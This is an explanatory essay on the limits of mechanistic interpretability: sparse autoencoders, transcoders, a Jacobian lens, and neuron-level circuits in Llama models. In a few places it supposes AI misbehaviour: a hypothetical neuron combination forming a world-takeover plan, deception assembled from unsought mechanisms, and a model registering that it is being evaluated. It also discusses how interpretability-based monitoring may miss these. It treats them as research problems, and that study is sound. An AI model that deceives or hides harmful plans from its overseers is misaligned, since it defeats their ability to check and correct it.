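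A concept without its own direction may still be represented by a combination of other directions. Templeton and colleagues point out that "large non-capital city" and "in New York State" together identify New York City. If the model represents coffee shops in a similar way, Olah's estimate is far too high. If it doesn't, the computation needed to find them rises steeply. Templeton and colleagues estimate that a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion active directions. They also expect the necessary training data to grow in proportion to the number of directions. Computation grows with the product of the two, so a hundred times as many directions would take about 10,000 times as much computation. Olah leaves open whether a much more efficient method could change this.

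Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, use "dark matter" differently, to mean the part of the activations that an autoencoder fails to reconstruct. They cite a 2024 scaling study from OpenAI in which this error seemed to level off above zero as dictionaries grew. If so, adding directions to the dictionary would never remove all of the error.

To find out what the error consists of, they tried to predict it from the activation vector using a linear map. Suppose a vector is the sum of three features with perpendicular directions, and the dictionary contains only two of them. The error is then the third feature, which a linear map can pick out exactly. If the error consisted only of such missing features, a linear map should be able to predict most of it.

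They ran this test on about 247,000 activation vectors from Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models, using published autoencoders. The linear map explained between 15 and 72 per cent of the variance in the error, depending on the autoencoder. In the middle layers of Gemma 2, the unexplained part of the error stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew, provided the number of active directions was held fixed.

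This nonlinear part also seems to contain fewer missing features. A new autoencoder trained on it left 59 per cent of the variance unexplained, compared with 54 per cent for one trained on the linear part, and the directions it learned were slightly harder to describe. These differences are modest. Leaving out the nonlinear part damaged the model's predictions about as much as its size would suggest, so it isn't harmless noise. A better encoder with the same dictionary barely reduced the nonlinear part.

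Engels and colleagues leave open the possibility that the error can be explained. They could predict up to about 10 per cent of it from the autoencoders of earlier components. They think autoencoders can still be made "better, not just bigger", and suggest trying penalties other than sparsity.

### Different seeds, different directions

If an autoencoder finds the features that a model uses, a second autoencoder trained on the same model should find them too. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the autoencoder's random seed. When they trained autoencoders with about 131,000 directions each on one MLP block of Llama 3 8B, two autoencoders shared only 30 per cent of their directions. They saw similar disagreement in three language models and with several types of autoencoder. The state-of-the-art top-k type depended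 more on the seed than the older ReLU type with an L1 penalty did, even with the same number of active directions.

This seems to conflict with the earlier work. Bricken and colleagues compared autoencoders trained on two different one-layer models, where matches ought to be harder to find. The median direction in one had a match in the other with a correlation of 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. But they used the more stable L1 type of autoencoder and a much smaller dictionary on a much smaller model, so both results could be right.

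Bricken and colleagues suggest a possible reply, that two runs may divide the same territory differently. Each run may also find a different part of a longer list of features. If a model had 437,000 equally prominent features and each run found a random 131,000 of them, the runs would share only 30 per cent of their directions, even though every direction was genuine. Real features differ in prominence, so the runs should overlap more on the prominent ones. Training many autoencoders and pooling their directions would help test this. If the number of distinct directions levelled off, there would probably be a definite list to find.

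Paulo and Belrose regard an autoencoder's output as a useful way of dividing up the activations, not as a list of the features the model "truly" uses.

### Directions that split

The directions also change with the size of the dictionary. Near its direction for the Golden Gate Bridge, Claude 3 Sonnet's dictionaries had the following numbers of directions for San Francisco:

| Directions in the dictionary | Never active in the sample | Directions for San Francisco |
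|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2% | 1 |
| 4 million | 35% | 2 |
| 34 million | 65% | 11 |

Engels and colleagues cite work by Bussmann and co-authors showing that a larger dictionary adds some directions for things the smaller one missed and others that are finer versions of directions the smaller one already had. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, a related 2025 paper by Leask and co-authors, describes training a second autoencoder on the directions of the first. Many of those directions broke into simpler parts. A direction for Einstein, for example, broke into parts for scientists, Germany and famous people. Some of the finer directions in larger dictionaries are therefore combinations, so enlarging a dictionary doesn't simply bring it closer to a set of basic units.

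Sometimes the finer directions reflect a real distinction in the model. In the one-layer model, a single direction for Base64 text split into three. One responded mostly to letters and another to digits. The third looked arbitrary until the team decoded the strings it responded to and found ordinary text. Separating digits from letters also made sense because the tokeniser usually merges neighbouring digits into one token. A single digit is therefore rarely followed by another digit token, and the direction for digits lowered the probability of digits coming next.

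Bricken and colleagues see splitting as fairly benign. They think small dictionaries summarise what larger ones show in detail, so finding the correct number of directions matters less than one might expect. That works well for exploring a model, but less well for counting its features or claiming to have found them all, because the count depends on the dictionary size the researchers chose.

### High scores for untrained models

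A transformer with random weights has learned nothing from text, so an autoencoder should find much less in it to describe. Heap, Lawson and colleagues tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained top-k autoencoders on each ordinary model and on several randomised versions. One version used the model's weights from before training. In others, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of similar size, sometimes keeping the trained token embeddings.

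For 100 directions from each autoencoder, a language model wrote descriptions and then used them to judge which marked tokens in new texts actually activated the direction. The scores for trained and randomised models were often similar, especially for the larger models. As a control, the team gave every occurrence of a token a new random embedding, so that nothing about the text was consistent, and the scores fell to about chance.

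A random network may preserve much of its input's structure. If the token "span" always enters the network as the same vector, it will usually have a recognisable effect on later layers, whatever the weights are. A direction that responds to "span" is easy to describe and gets a high score. In trained models, directions in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, while in the randomised models they mostly continued to respond to one or a few.

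Bricken and colleagues ran a similar check in 2023 on their one-layer model with its weights shuffled. They found many directions for single tokens but couldn't make much sense of the others. They also argue that an autoencoder is trained only on activations, without information about how the rest of the model responds to them, so if a direction for Arabic script also makes Arabic characters more likely, that agreement must come from the model.

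This reply is convincing for directions that researchers have tested by changing them, but not for average description scores, which take much less work to produce and so are more common. Heap and colleagues accept that some directions come from learned computation, and recommend that researchers routinely compare their scores with those from a random model.

### Practical tasks

In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results on using sparse autoencoders for practical tasks. Simple linear classifiers trained on the raw activations detected harmful requests better than classifiers built from autoencoder directions, and the team made autoencoder research a lower priority. *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice* (2025) cites a study of steering in which "even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders".

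Defenders reply that these tasks don't suit the tool. A 2025 paper by Peng and co-authors, cited in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), states this position in its title, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. A classifier needs labelled examples, so it can only find concepts somebody already had in mind, and nobody would have thought to collect examples of Base64 strings that encode ordinary text.

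That is a reasonable division of labour, though it gives up some of the original ambition, since monitoring a model for deception means looking for a known concept. The negative results also give premise 3 little support, because the classifiers that performed best use a single direction in the same activations. The results show that autoencoders aren't the best way to find that direction.

### Reading the computation

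An autoencoder describes the activations at one place, but not how the model produced them. A transcoder, which imitates a whole MLP block, instead predicts the block's output y from its input x:

y ≈ c + Σ ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ) dᵢ

As in an autoencoder, a penalty or a top-k rule keeps most units off. Each unit has input and output weights, so researchers can use these weights to estimate how strongly a unit in one layer drives a unit in a later one.

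A transcoder leaves out the attention blocks and whatever it fails to predict. It may also produce the right output by a different method from the MLP's. Suppose an MLP multiplies two digits using the difference between two squares. A transcoder could learn 100 units, one for each pair of digits, each writing the correct product. It would be accurate, sparse and easy to describe, but it would be a multiplication table rather than the general formula the MLP uses. Someone who read the transcoder would wrongly predict the MLP's output if an intervention moved an input to a value between digits, such as 2.5.

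Parameter decomposition tries to avoid this by dividing the model's own weights into components:

W = P₁ + P₂ + …

In 2025, Braun and co-authors introduced a method for splitting a model's weights into components and tested it on toy models with known mechanisms. The components must add up to the original weights, each should be simple, and only a few should matter for any given input. For example, a layer that copies its first input and doubles its second has a weight matrix with 1 and 2 on the diagonal. The method could split this matrix into one component that copies and another that doubles. On the input (3, 0), removing the doubling component doesn't change the output, because the second input is 0.

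This method identifies mechanisms rather than the contents of an activation vector, so someone must still work out what each component's inputs and outputs mean. The components it finds can also depend on how it balances keeping each component simple against using few of them, much as the directions an autoencoder finds depend on its dictionary size.

### Features that aren't separate directions

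Autoencoders and most transcoders assume that features are separate directions. Engels and colleagues cite evidence that some aren't, including circular representations in Mistral and Llama models. For instance, a model can place the days of the week around a circle, so that moving three days forward is a rotation.

Suppose a feature can take any position on a circle of radius 1, and an autoencoder can use only one direction at a time. With seven evenly spaced directions, the worst squared error is 19 per cent. With 70, it falls to 0.2 per cent. The autoencoder can always reduce the error by splitting its directions further, even though the model has only one circle. Training from another seed could rotate all the directions by a few degrees without changing the error. In this example, both the splitting and the disagreement between seeds come from describing a curve as a list of directions,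 even though the model itself is quite simple.

Olah thinks that features of this kind would require little change to most interpretability work. He thinks it matters more that features add together and that a stronger feature is a longer vector in the same direction. A circle can satisfy both conditions. To tell a curve from a set of separate features, he suggests looking for continuity. If the model represents midnight on Tuesday as a point between Tuesday and Wednesday, that would be some evidence for a curve.

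Olah says researchers would be "back to the drawing board" if features didn't add together. Engels and colleagues cite one possible example, "onion-like" features that don't lie in any linear subspace, but these come from small recurrent networks trained on synthetic data, not from transformers.

### Representations close to words

Anthropic's July 2026 paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* takes a different approach and starts with the vocabulary. For each token, it computes the direction in a given layer that makes the model more likely to produce that token, now or later in the text. The method, called the Jacobian lens, works as follows:

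1. Measure how a small change to the residual stream at one token would change the final layer's residual stream at that token and every later one.
2. Average these effects over many positions and 1,000 prompts to get one matrix, J, for the layer.
3. To read an activation h, multiply it by J, normalise the result and apply the unembedding matrix. This gives a score for every token in the vocabulary.

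The averaging removes effects specific to a particular text. When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, the lens gave high scores to "halfway" and "done" during the count, although neither word was in the prompt or the answer. On other prompts, it has picked up a bug in code and words such as "fake" when the model was being evaluated.

The J-space is the set of activations that a few of these directions can express. According to Anthropic's summary of the work, a model that can't use its J-space still writes fluently, recalls simple facts and uses correct grammar, but can no longer do more complex reasoning. This is good evidence that the directions affect what the model does and don't merely correlate with it.

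The labels don't depend on the random seed, because each direction belongs to a known token. But there are more tokens than dimensions, so an activation can still have many decompositions, and the researchers have to choose how many directions to allow. The lens also produces mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and in its basic form it covers only concepts that correspond to single tokens. Most of the model's processing lies outside the J-space, so a reader could learn a good deal about what the model is reasoning about but almost nothing about how it produces grammatical sentences.

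### Is the limit in the model?

Different seeds give different directions for the same model, so the disagreement can't come from differences in the model. Some of it must come from the method, since the L1 type is more stable. The rest may come from assuming that there is one correct list of directions. *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (Smith, 2024) argues, in Engels and colleagues' summary, that the evidence supports only the claim that some features are directions.

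Reconstruction alone also can't reliably separate two features that always occur together in the data, as *From Approximation to Emergence* points out. Researchers could try to write texts that contain one without the other, but they would first have to suspect that there were two features.

The constant nonlinear error is harder to explain. It could come from curved features, from the way autoencoders enforce sparsity, or from dense structure in the activations that no short list of features would describe. The last possibility would be the worst for interpretability, but Engels and colleagues have tested too few alternatives to sparse autoencoders to establish it.

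Olah's rare features come closest to a limit in the model itself, but the difficulty would come from how much the model knows. Any system that stored as many separate facts would need a description of similar length. No one could read a telephone directory with a billion entries from cover to cover, but anyone can look up a number in it. Reading a language model in the same way would require a method for finding the features relevant to a question without first extracting all the others.

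Premise 3 is therefore too strong. The direction for errors in code and some of the J-space are readable by a fairly demanding standard, and reading them doesn't require each neuron to have a single meaning. But researchers lack a set of units that covers a whole model, stays the same when they repeat the analysis, and accounts for nearly all of the model's behaviour.

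## Does reading every neuron amount to understanding the model?

Even if every neuron in a large language model had a single meaning and researchers had a complete list of correct labels, they would still have to turn the list into an account of the model. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* describes the hope behind much of this work: to explain each neuron and attention head, then combine the explanations. Combining them is a separate problem, which a researcher at Anthropic recalled in 2024 that he might have ranked a year earlier just behind superposition among the field's open problems.

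### What the labels leave out

A list of neurons doesn't explain how attention heads move information between tokens. In "The keys to the cabinet", a neuron correctly labeled "plural noun" may be active on "keys". But the model chooses between "is" and "are" at "cabinet", so the neuron helps only if some head copies its signal forward. If the head attends to the wrong noun, the model may well write "is" even though the neuron's label is correct. The heads need their own explanations, and many of them also seem to respond to unrelated things.

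Labels for single neurons can also leave out how neurons combine. If a later neuron computes a logical AND, so that it is active only when neurons A and B both are, a good label for it would cover the combination. But many neurons can interact in this way at once, or jointly determine where an attention head attends, without any single neuron representing the combination.

Many weak effects can also add up to a strong one. How strongly one neuron drives a later one depends on the dot product of the first neuron's output weights and the second's input weights. In a stream with 4,096 dimensions, the overlap between two random directions is usually small enough to ignore. But if 10,000 neurons are active at a strength of 1 and their effects have random signs, the total is typically about 1.6, which is more than one of them would contribute if its output direction exactly matched the later neuron's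 input direction. The total may still be fairly predictable, since Shabalin and Piotrowski could replace much of what weak activations do with a fixed correction.

Most labels describe what activates a neuron, which Cammarata now thinks is less useful than describing what the neuron does to the rest of the network. Hyperdimensional quotes him comparing neurons to control flow, the part of a program that determines which instructions run. Neurons often gate a region of the network, so he would rather ask what a neuron lets through and what it keeps out. A label such as "legal text" would then need a second part describing which later neurons the labeled neuron switches on or off.

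### Half a trillion pairs

A million neurons form about half a trillion pairs and roughly 170 quadrillion groups of three. Nobody could check all these combinations, but most of them probably don't need checking.

Many pairs are rarely active together. If each neuron is active on a random 1 per cent of tokens, about 10,000 are active on any one token, and they form 50 million pairs, or one ten-thousandth of all possible pairs. However, attention can also bring together neurons that were active on different tokens.

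When two neurons are active together, their effects often just add up. Suppose a later neuron already has a weighted sum of 3, neuron A adds 0.5 and neuron B subtracts 0.2. The result is 3.3, and A's contribution is 0.5 whether or not B is active. Someone who understands A and B separately also understands the pair. The pair needs a joint explanation only if a nonlinear step, such as a ReLU near its threshold, makes the effect of one neuron depend on the other.

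So the number of possible pairs is a poor guide to the difficulty. A better guide is how many neurons and connections the model needs for a given behaviour.

### About 200 neurons for a verb

Arora and colleagues, at Stanford University and the research organisation Transluce, have some of the best evidence on this. They tested whether Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with about 459,000 neurons, makes verbs agree with their subjects. After "The parents", it should rate "are" as more likely than "is". After "The athlete that the managers like", it should choose "does" to agree with "athlete", even though the plural "managers" is nearer.

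For each of four such tasks, the team ranked neurons on 300 pairs of sentences and kept the highest-ranked ones as the circuit. They tested it on 40 new pairs. The measure was the gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong verb:

faithfulness = (gap with the circuit − gap without neurons) / (gap in the full model − gap without neurons)

Here "without neurons" means every neuron takes its average value instead of responding to the sentence. If the gap is 4 in the full model, 0 without neurons and 3.6 with only the circuit, faithfulness is 0.9. A second score, completeness, applies the same formula to the model with only the circuit removed. It should be close to 0, because otherwise the rest of the model can do the task too.

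With only about 200 neurons, or one in 2,300, both scores were nearly perfect. This count treats the same neuron at two token positions as two units. The circuit is only part of the mechanism, because its units were MLP neurons and the attention blocks kept running.

Earlier comparisons found that neurons gave much larger circuits than sparse autoencoders did. Arora and colleagues trace the difference to two choices. One was to use the MLP block's output, after the block has multiplied each activation by its output weights. That output is in the coordinates of the residual stream, which has no privileged basis. Using the neurons' own activations instead made circuits about 100 times smaller.

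The other choice was how to rank the neurons. The standard method, integrated gradients, changes activations in small steps and averages the estimated effects, which is slow and can be noisy. The team used a method called RelP:

1. Run the model on a sentence and record its activations.
2. Hold the nonlinear parts at their values for that sentence. These are the attention shares, the normalisation divisors and the valve in each gated neuron.
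3. Calculate, in a single backward pass, how much the gap would change for each unit of a neuron's activation.
4. Multiply this by the difference between the neuron's activation on the original sentence and on the version with the other subject.

If a neuron's activation is 2 for "parents" and 0.5 for "parent", and each unit of activation widens the gap by 0.3, its score is 1.5 × 0.3 = 0.45. Gated neurons need a correction because they multiply two quantities that both depend on the stream. If the quantities are 2 and 3, their product is 6, but this calculation would credit 6 to each, or 12 in total, so RelP halves the credit.

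With RelP, circuits built from neurons were about as small and faithful as those built from published autoencoders for the same model. The comparison was fairly favorable to the autoencoders because their circuits could include the reconstruction error as an extra unit. In Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, neurons performed nearly as well as the autoencoder directions.

The connections between neurons are less sparse. Starting from the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons, Arora and colleagues looked for the smallest set of connections that would preserve the behaviour. They needed about 100,000 to get faithfulness above 80 per cent. They also describe this as a tenth of the candidate connections, which would be closer to 50,000. Even the lower figure is 50 connections per neuron for one rule of grammar. Some of these connections may be unnecessary, since the team ranked them one by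 one and didn't search for the best combination.

### From Dallas to Austin

A second experiment better shows what a person could learn from such a circuit. The team asked the chat version of the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They kept every neuron that accounted for at least 0.5 per cent of the combined score of the five most likely next tokens, which left 257. From these they picked 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

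The groups suggest that the model goes from Dallas to Texas, then from Texas to Austin. To test this, the team multiplied each group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4. Changing five of the six groups altered the model's top answer in ways that fitted their supposed roles. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for instance, made the model name the capital of another state. Changing the sixth, the "state" group, did not alter the top answer.

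Changing the activation of just one neuron pole in the "say a capital" group could switch the top answer from the capital to the state for most of 50 questions about different states.

So people can read part of this computation through neurons and use that to predict what an intervention will do. But the account covers 23 of the 257 neurons, and the team chose those 23 partly because their descriptions made sense. Arora and colleagues concede that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. They propose grouping neurons and improving the automatic descriptions, and say that their later system makes substantial progress on both.

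### Harmless parts, harmful plans

Neel Nanda's objection would apply even if every label were correct. In his example, reported by Hindustan Times, a neuron for pointed objects forms part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks. The example is deliberately silly, but the Dallas circuit contains a harmless example of the same problem. One neuron that helps the model say "Austin" is described as "words ending in 'un'", so anyone searching the labels for Texas or state capitals would miss it.

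Researchers can get around this by starting from the harmful behaviour and tracing it back, as Arora and colleagues did with verbs and capitals. This requires an example of the behaviour, so researchers have nothing to trace if a plan depends on a kind of input that nobody has tried.

Nanda also worries that it will be hard to guarantee a complete picture, and the usual scores don't guarantee one. Faithfulness is an average over test sentences, so a circuit could reproduce the model's behaviour perfectly on 99 sentences, fail completely on the hundredth and still score about 0.99. That is an excellent result for studying grammar, but it isn't enough to show that a model never does something dangerous, because the dangerous behaviour may occur only on the hundredth sentence.

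Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that we understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of top models, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. This need not conflict with Cammarata's audits, because someone could label nine in ten neurons well and still understand only one in 10,000 of the ways they work together. Hilton's number is presumably a rough guess, since there is no agreed way to measure the total.

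Chris Potts of Stanford University says more bluntly that Cammarata's essay is little more than a hunch and doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. That seems too strong if the audits hold up, because a reliable label gives researchers something to test when they trace a circuit. But Cammarata agrees that labels aren't enough. According to Newsroom America, he acknowledges that some people have taken his claims too far, that the reported work is not a full solution, and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

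### Is the whole too complicated to summarise?

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) object more generally, in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, that years of work have failed to provide insight into how AI systems behave, and they blame a flawed assumption at the foundation of the field. They worry that a system with so many interacting parts may have no accurate account short enough for a person to grasp.

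One person could read a label for every neuron in a model with a million neurons. At ten words per label and 250 words a minute, this would take about 17 working weeks. If each neuron also had 100 connections worth describing, at ten words each, the reader would need another 33 years and would have forgotten the first descriptions by the end.

Neurons that carry out a general procedure might have a short description, just as a multiplication table with a million entries follows from one rule. Separate facts, such as the names of a million streets, can't be summarized this way. A language model contains both procedures and facts, and no one knows in what proportion. The capitals circuit is mildly encouraging, because the same "say a capital" neuron took part in answers about many states.

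A complete and compact description of a model might still not be enough to predict its behaviour. The programmers of a chess engine can understand every line of its code without knowing which move it will make in a new position, and the quickest way to find out is to run it. They can explain the move afterwards and rule out some kinds of error beforehand. That understanding is useful, but weaker than being able to predict everything the engine will do.

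### Filling in the map

Cammarata expects understanding to get easier as it accumulates. In passages that thezvi reproduces, he compares a network to a crossword, in which each answer limits the possible answers around it. If researchers are unsure how to label a neuron in the Dallas circuit but have good labels for the neurons that feed into it, they can rule out labels that don't fit those inputs. He also says that larger models have narrower neurons, which are easier to recognise.

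This is a good reply to the worry that labels are unreliable. It works less well if one language model wrote all the labels, because they might share the same mistake and still be consistent with each other. It also doesn't settle how the work grows with the size of the model. A model with ten times as many neurons has ten times as many important connections to understand if each neuron has a fixed number of them, but 100 times as many if a fixed share of all pairs matters.

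He concludes from the crossword comparison that understanding the whole network may be easier than understanding only the parts people care about. Deception, for example, may consist of many smaller mechanisms that nobody would know to look for in advance. If so, incomplete reading is a more serious problem for safety work, because the unread parts could be the relevant ones.

Hyperdimensional reports that Cammarata expects AI agents to do much of this reading. That would save a lot of labour, but somebody still has to decide whether to trust the result. If a person checks 300 randomly chosen labels and finds no mistakes, they can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of all labels are wrong. In a model with a million neurons, that still allows for nearly 10,000 wrong labels. The check also doesn't cover the agents' claims about how neurons combine.

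Partial reading is enough for many purposes. An engineer who wants to know why a model gives a particular wrong answer can trace that answer and ignore the rest of the model. Sometimes very few neurons are involved. The forum post *Do we need sparsity afterall?* reports in its comments that changing about five late-layer neurons in Gemma 2 2B was sometimes enough to flip the model's decision, while other behaviours were more spread out. These were exploratory tests with only a few kinds of prompt.

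Showing that a model contains a certain mechanism takes much less evidence than showing that it contains no mechanism of a certain kind. One well-tested circuit is enough to show that a mechanism exists, but ruling out a kind of mechanism requires reading nearly all of the model, or an argument that covers the remaining parts without reading them one by one. Exame's *Uma nova teoria pode ajudar a decifrar o ‘pensamento’ da IA* (2026) makes the same distinction in its report on Cammarata's essay, noting that more legible systems would not prove that people can identify or prevent every dangerous behaviour.

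### Architecture or scale?

A limit of architecture would come from the transformer's design, so it should also affect small transformers and might disappear in a model of another kind. A limit of scale arises when a model has more parts than a person can attend to, so it should be absent from small transformers and present in any other system of similar size and complexity.

Some of the difficulty of understanding a transformer would remain if it were replaced with a program of a million short functions, all written and documented by people. Two harmless functions could still combine to do damage, and checking every combination would still be impossible. No one person would understand the whole program in detail. Programmers can, however, divide a program into modules and keep the connections between them few and explicit. Ordinary training doesn't require this, so a trained model may be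 harder to read than a program with the same number of parts. But that is a difference of degree, and the small circuits in weight-sparse transformers suggest that training can change it.

| Objection | If every neuron were perfectly monosemantic | In a program of the same size |
|---|---|---|
| A label covers only part of what a neuron responds to | Disappears | Mostly avoidable |
| Attention moves information that neuron labels don't cover | Remains | Takes another form |
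| Harmless parts combine to do harm | Remains | Remains |
| Many weak effects add up | Remains | Mostly avoidable |
| Nobody can be sure the account is complete | Remains, with fewer hidden minor roles | Remains |
| The account is too long for a person | Remains, and may get worse | Remains |

The account may get longer with clean neurons because the model may need more of them. In the example from Adler and Shavit's theorem, about 20,000 shared neurons could compute the same thing as a million clean ones. The clean version would have 50 times as many neurons to label, and half a trillion pairs of neurons instead of 200 million. But most of the extra pairs would have no important interaction, and each neuron would be far easier to describe, so the clean version could still be the better one to read.

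The objection about attention is the one most closely tied to the transformer, but even here the obstacle seems to be the amount of work. RelP holds each head's attention fixed, so the verb circuits don't explain why a head attends to "keys" and not "cabinet". Gao and colleagues were able to answer the equivalent question for their circuit that closes quotation marks, though they did so by hand and in a much smaller model.
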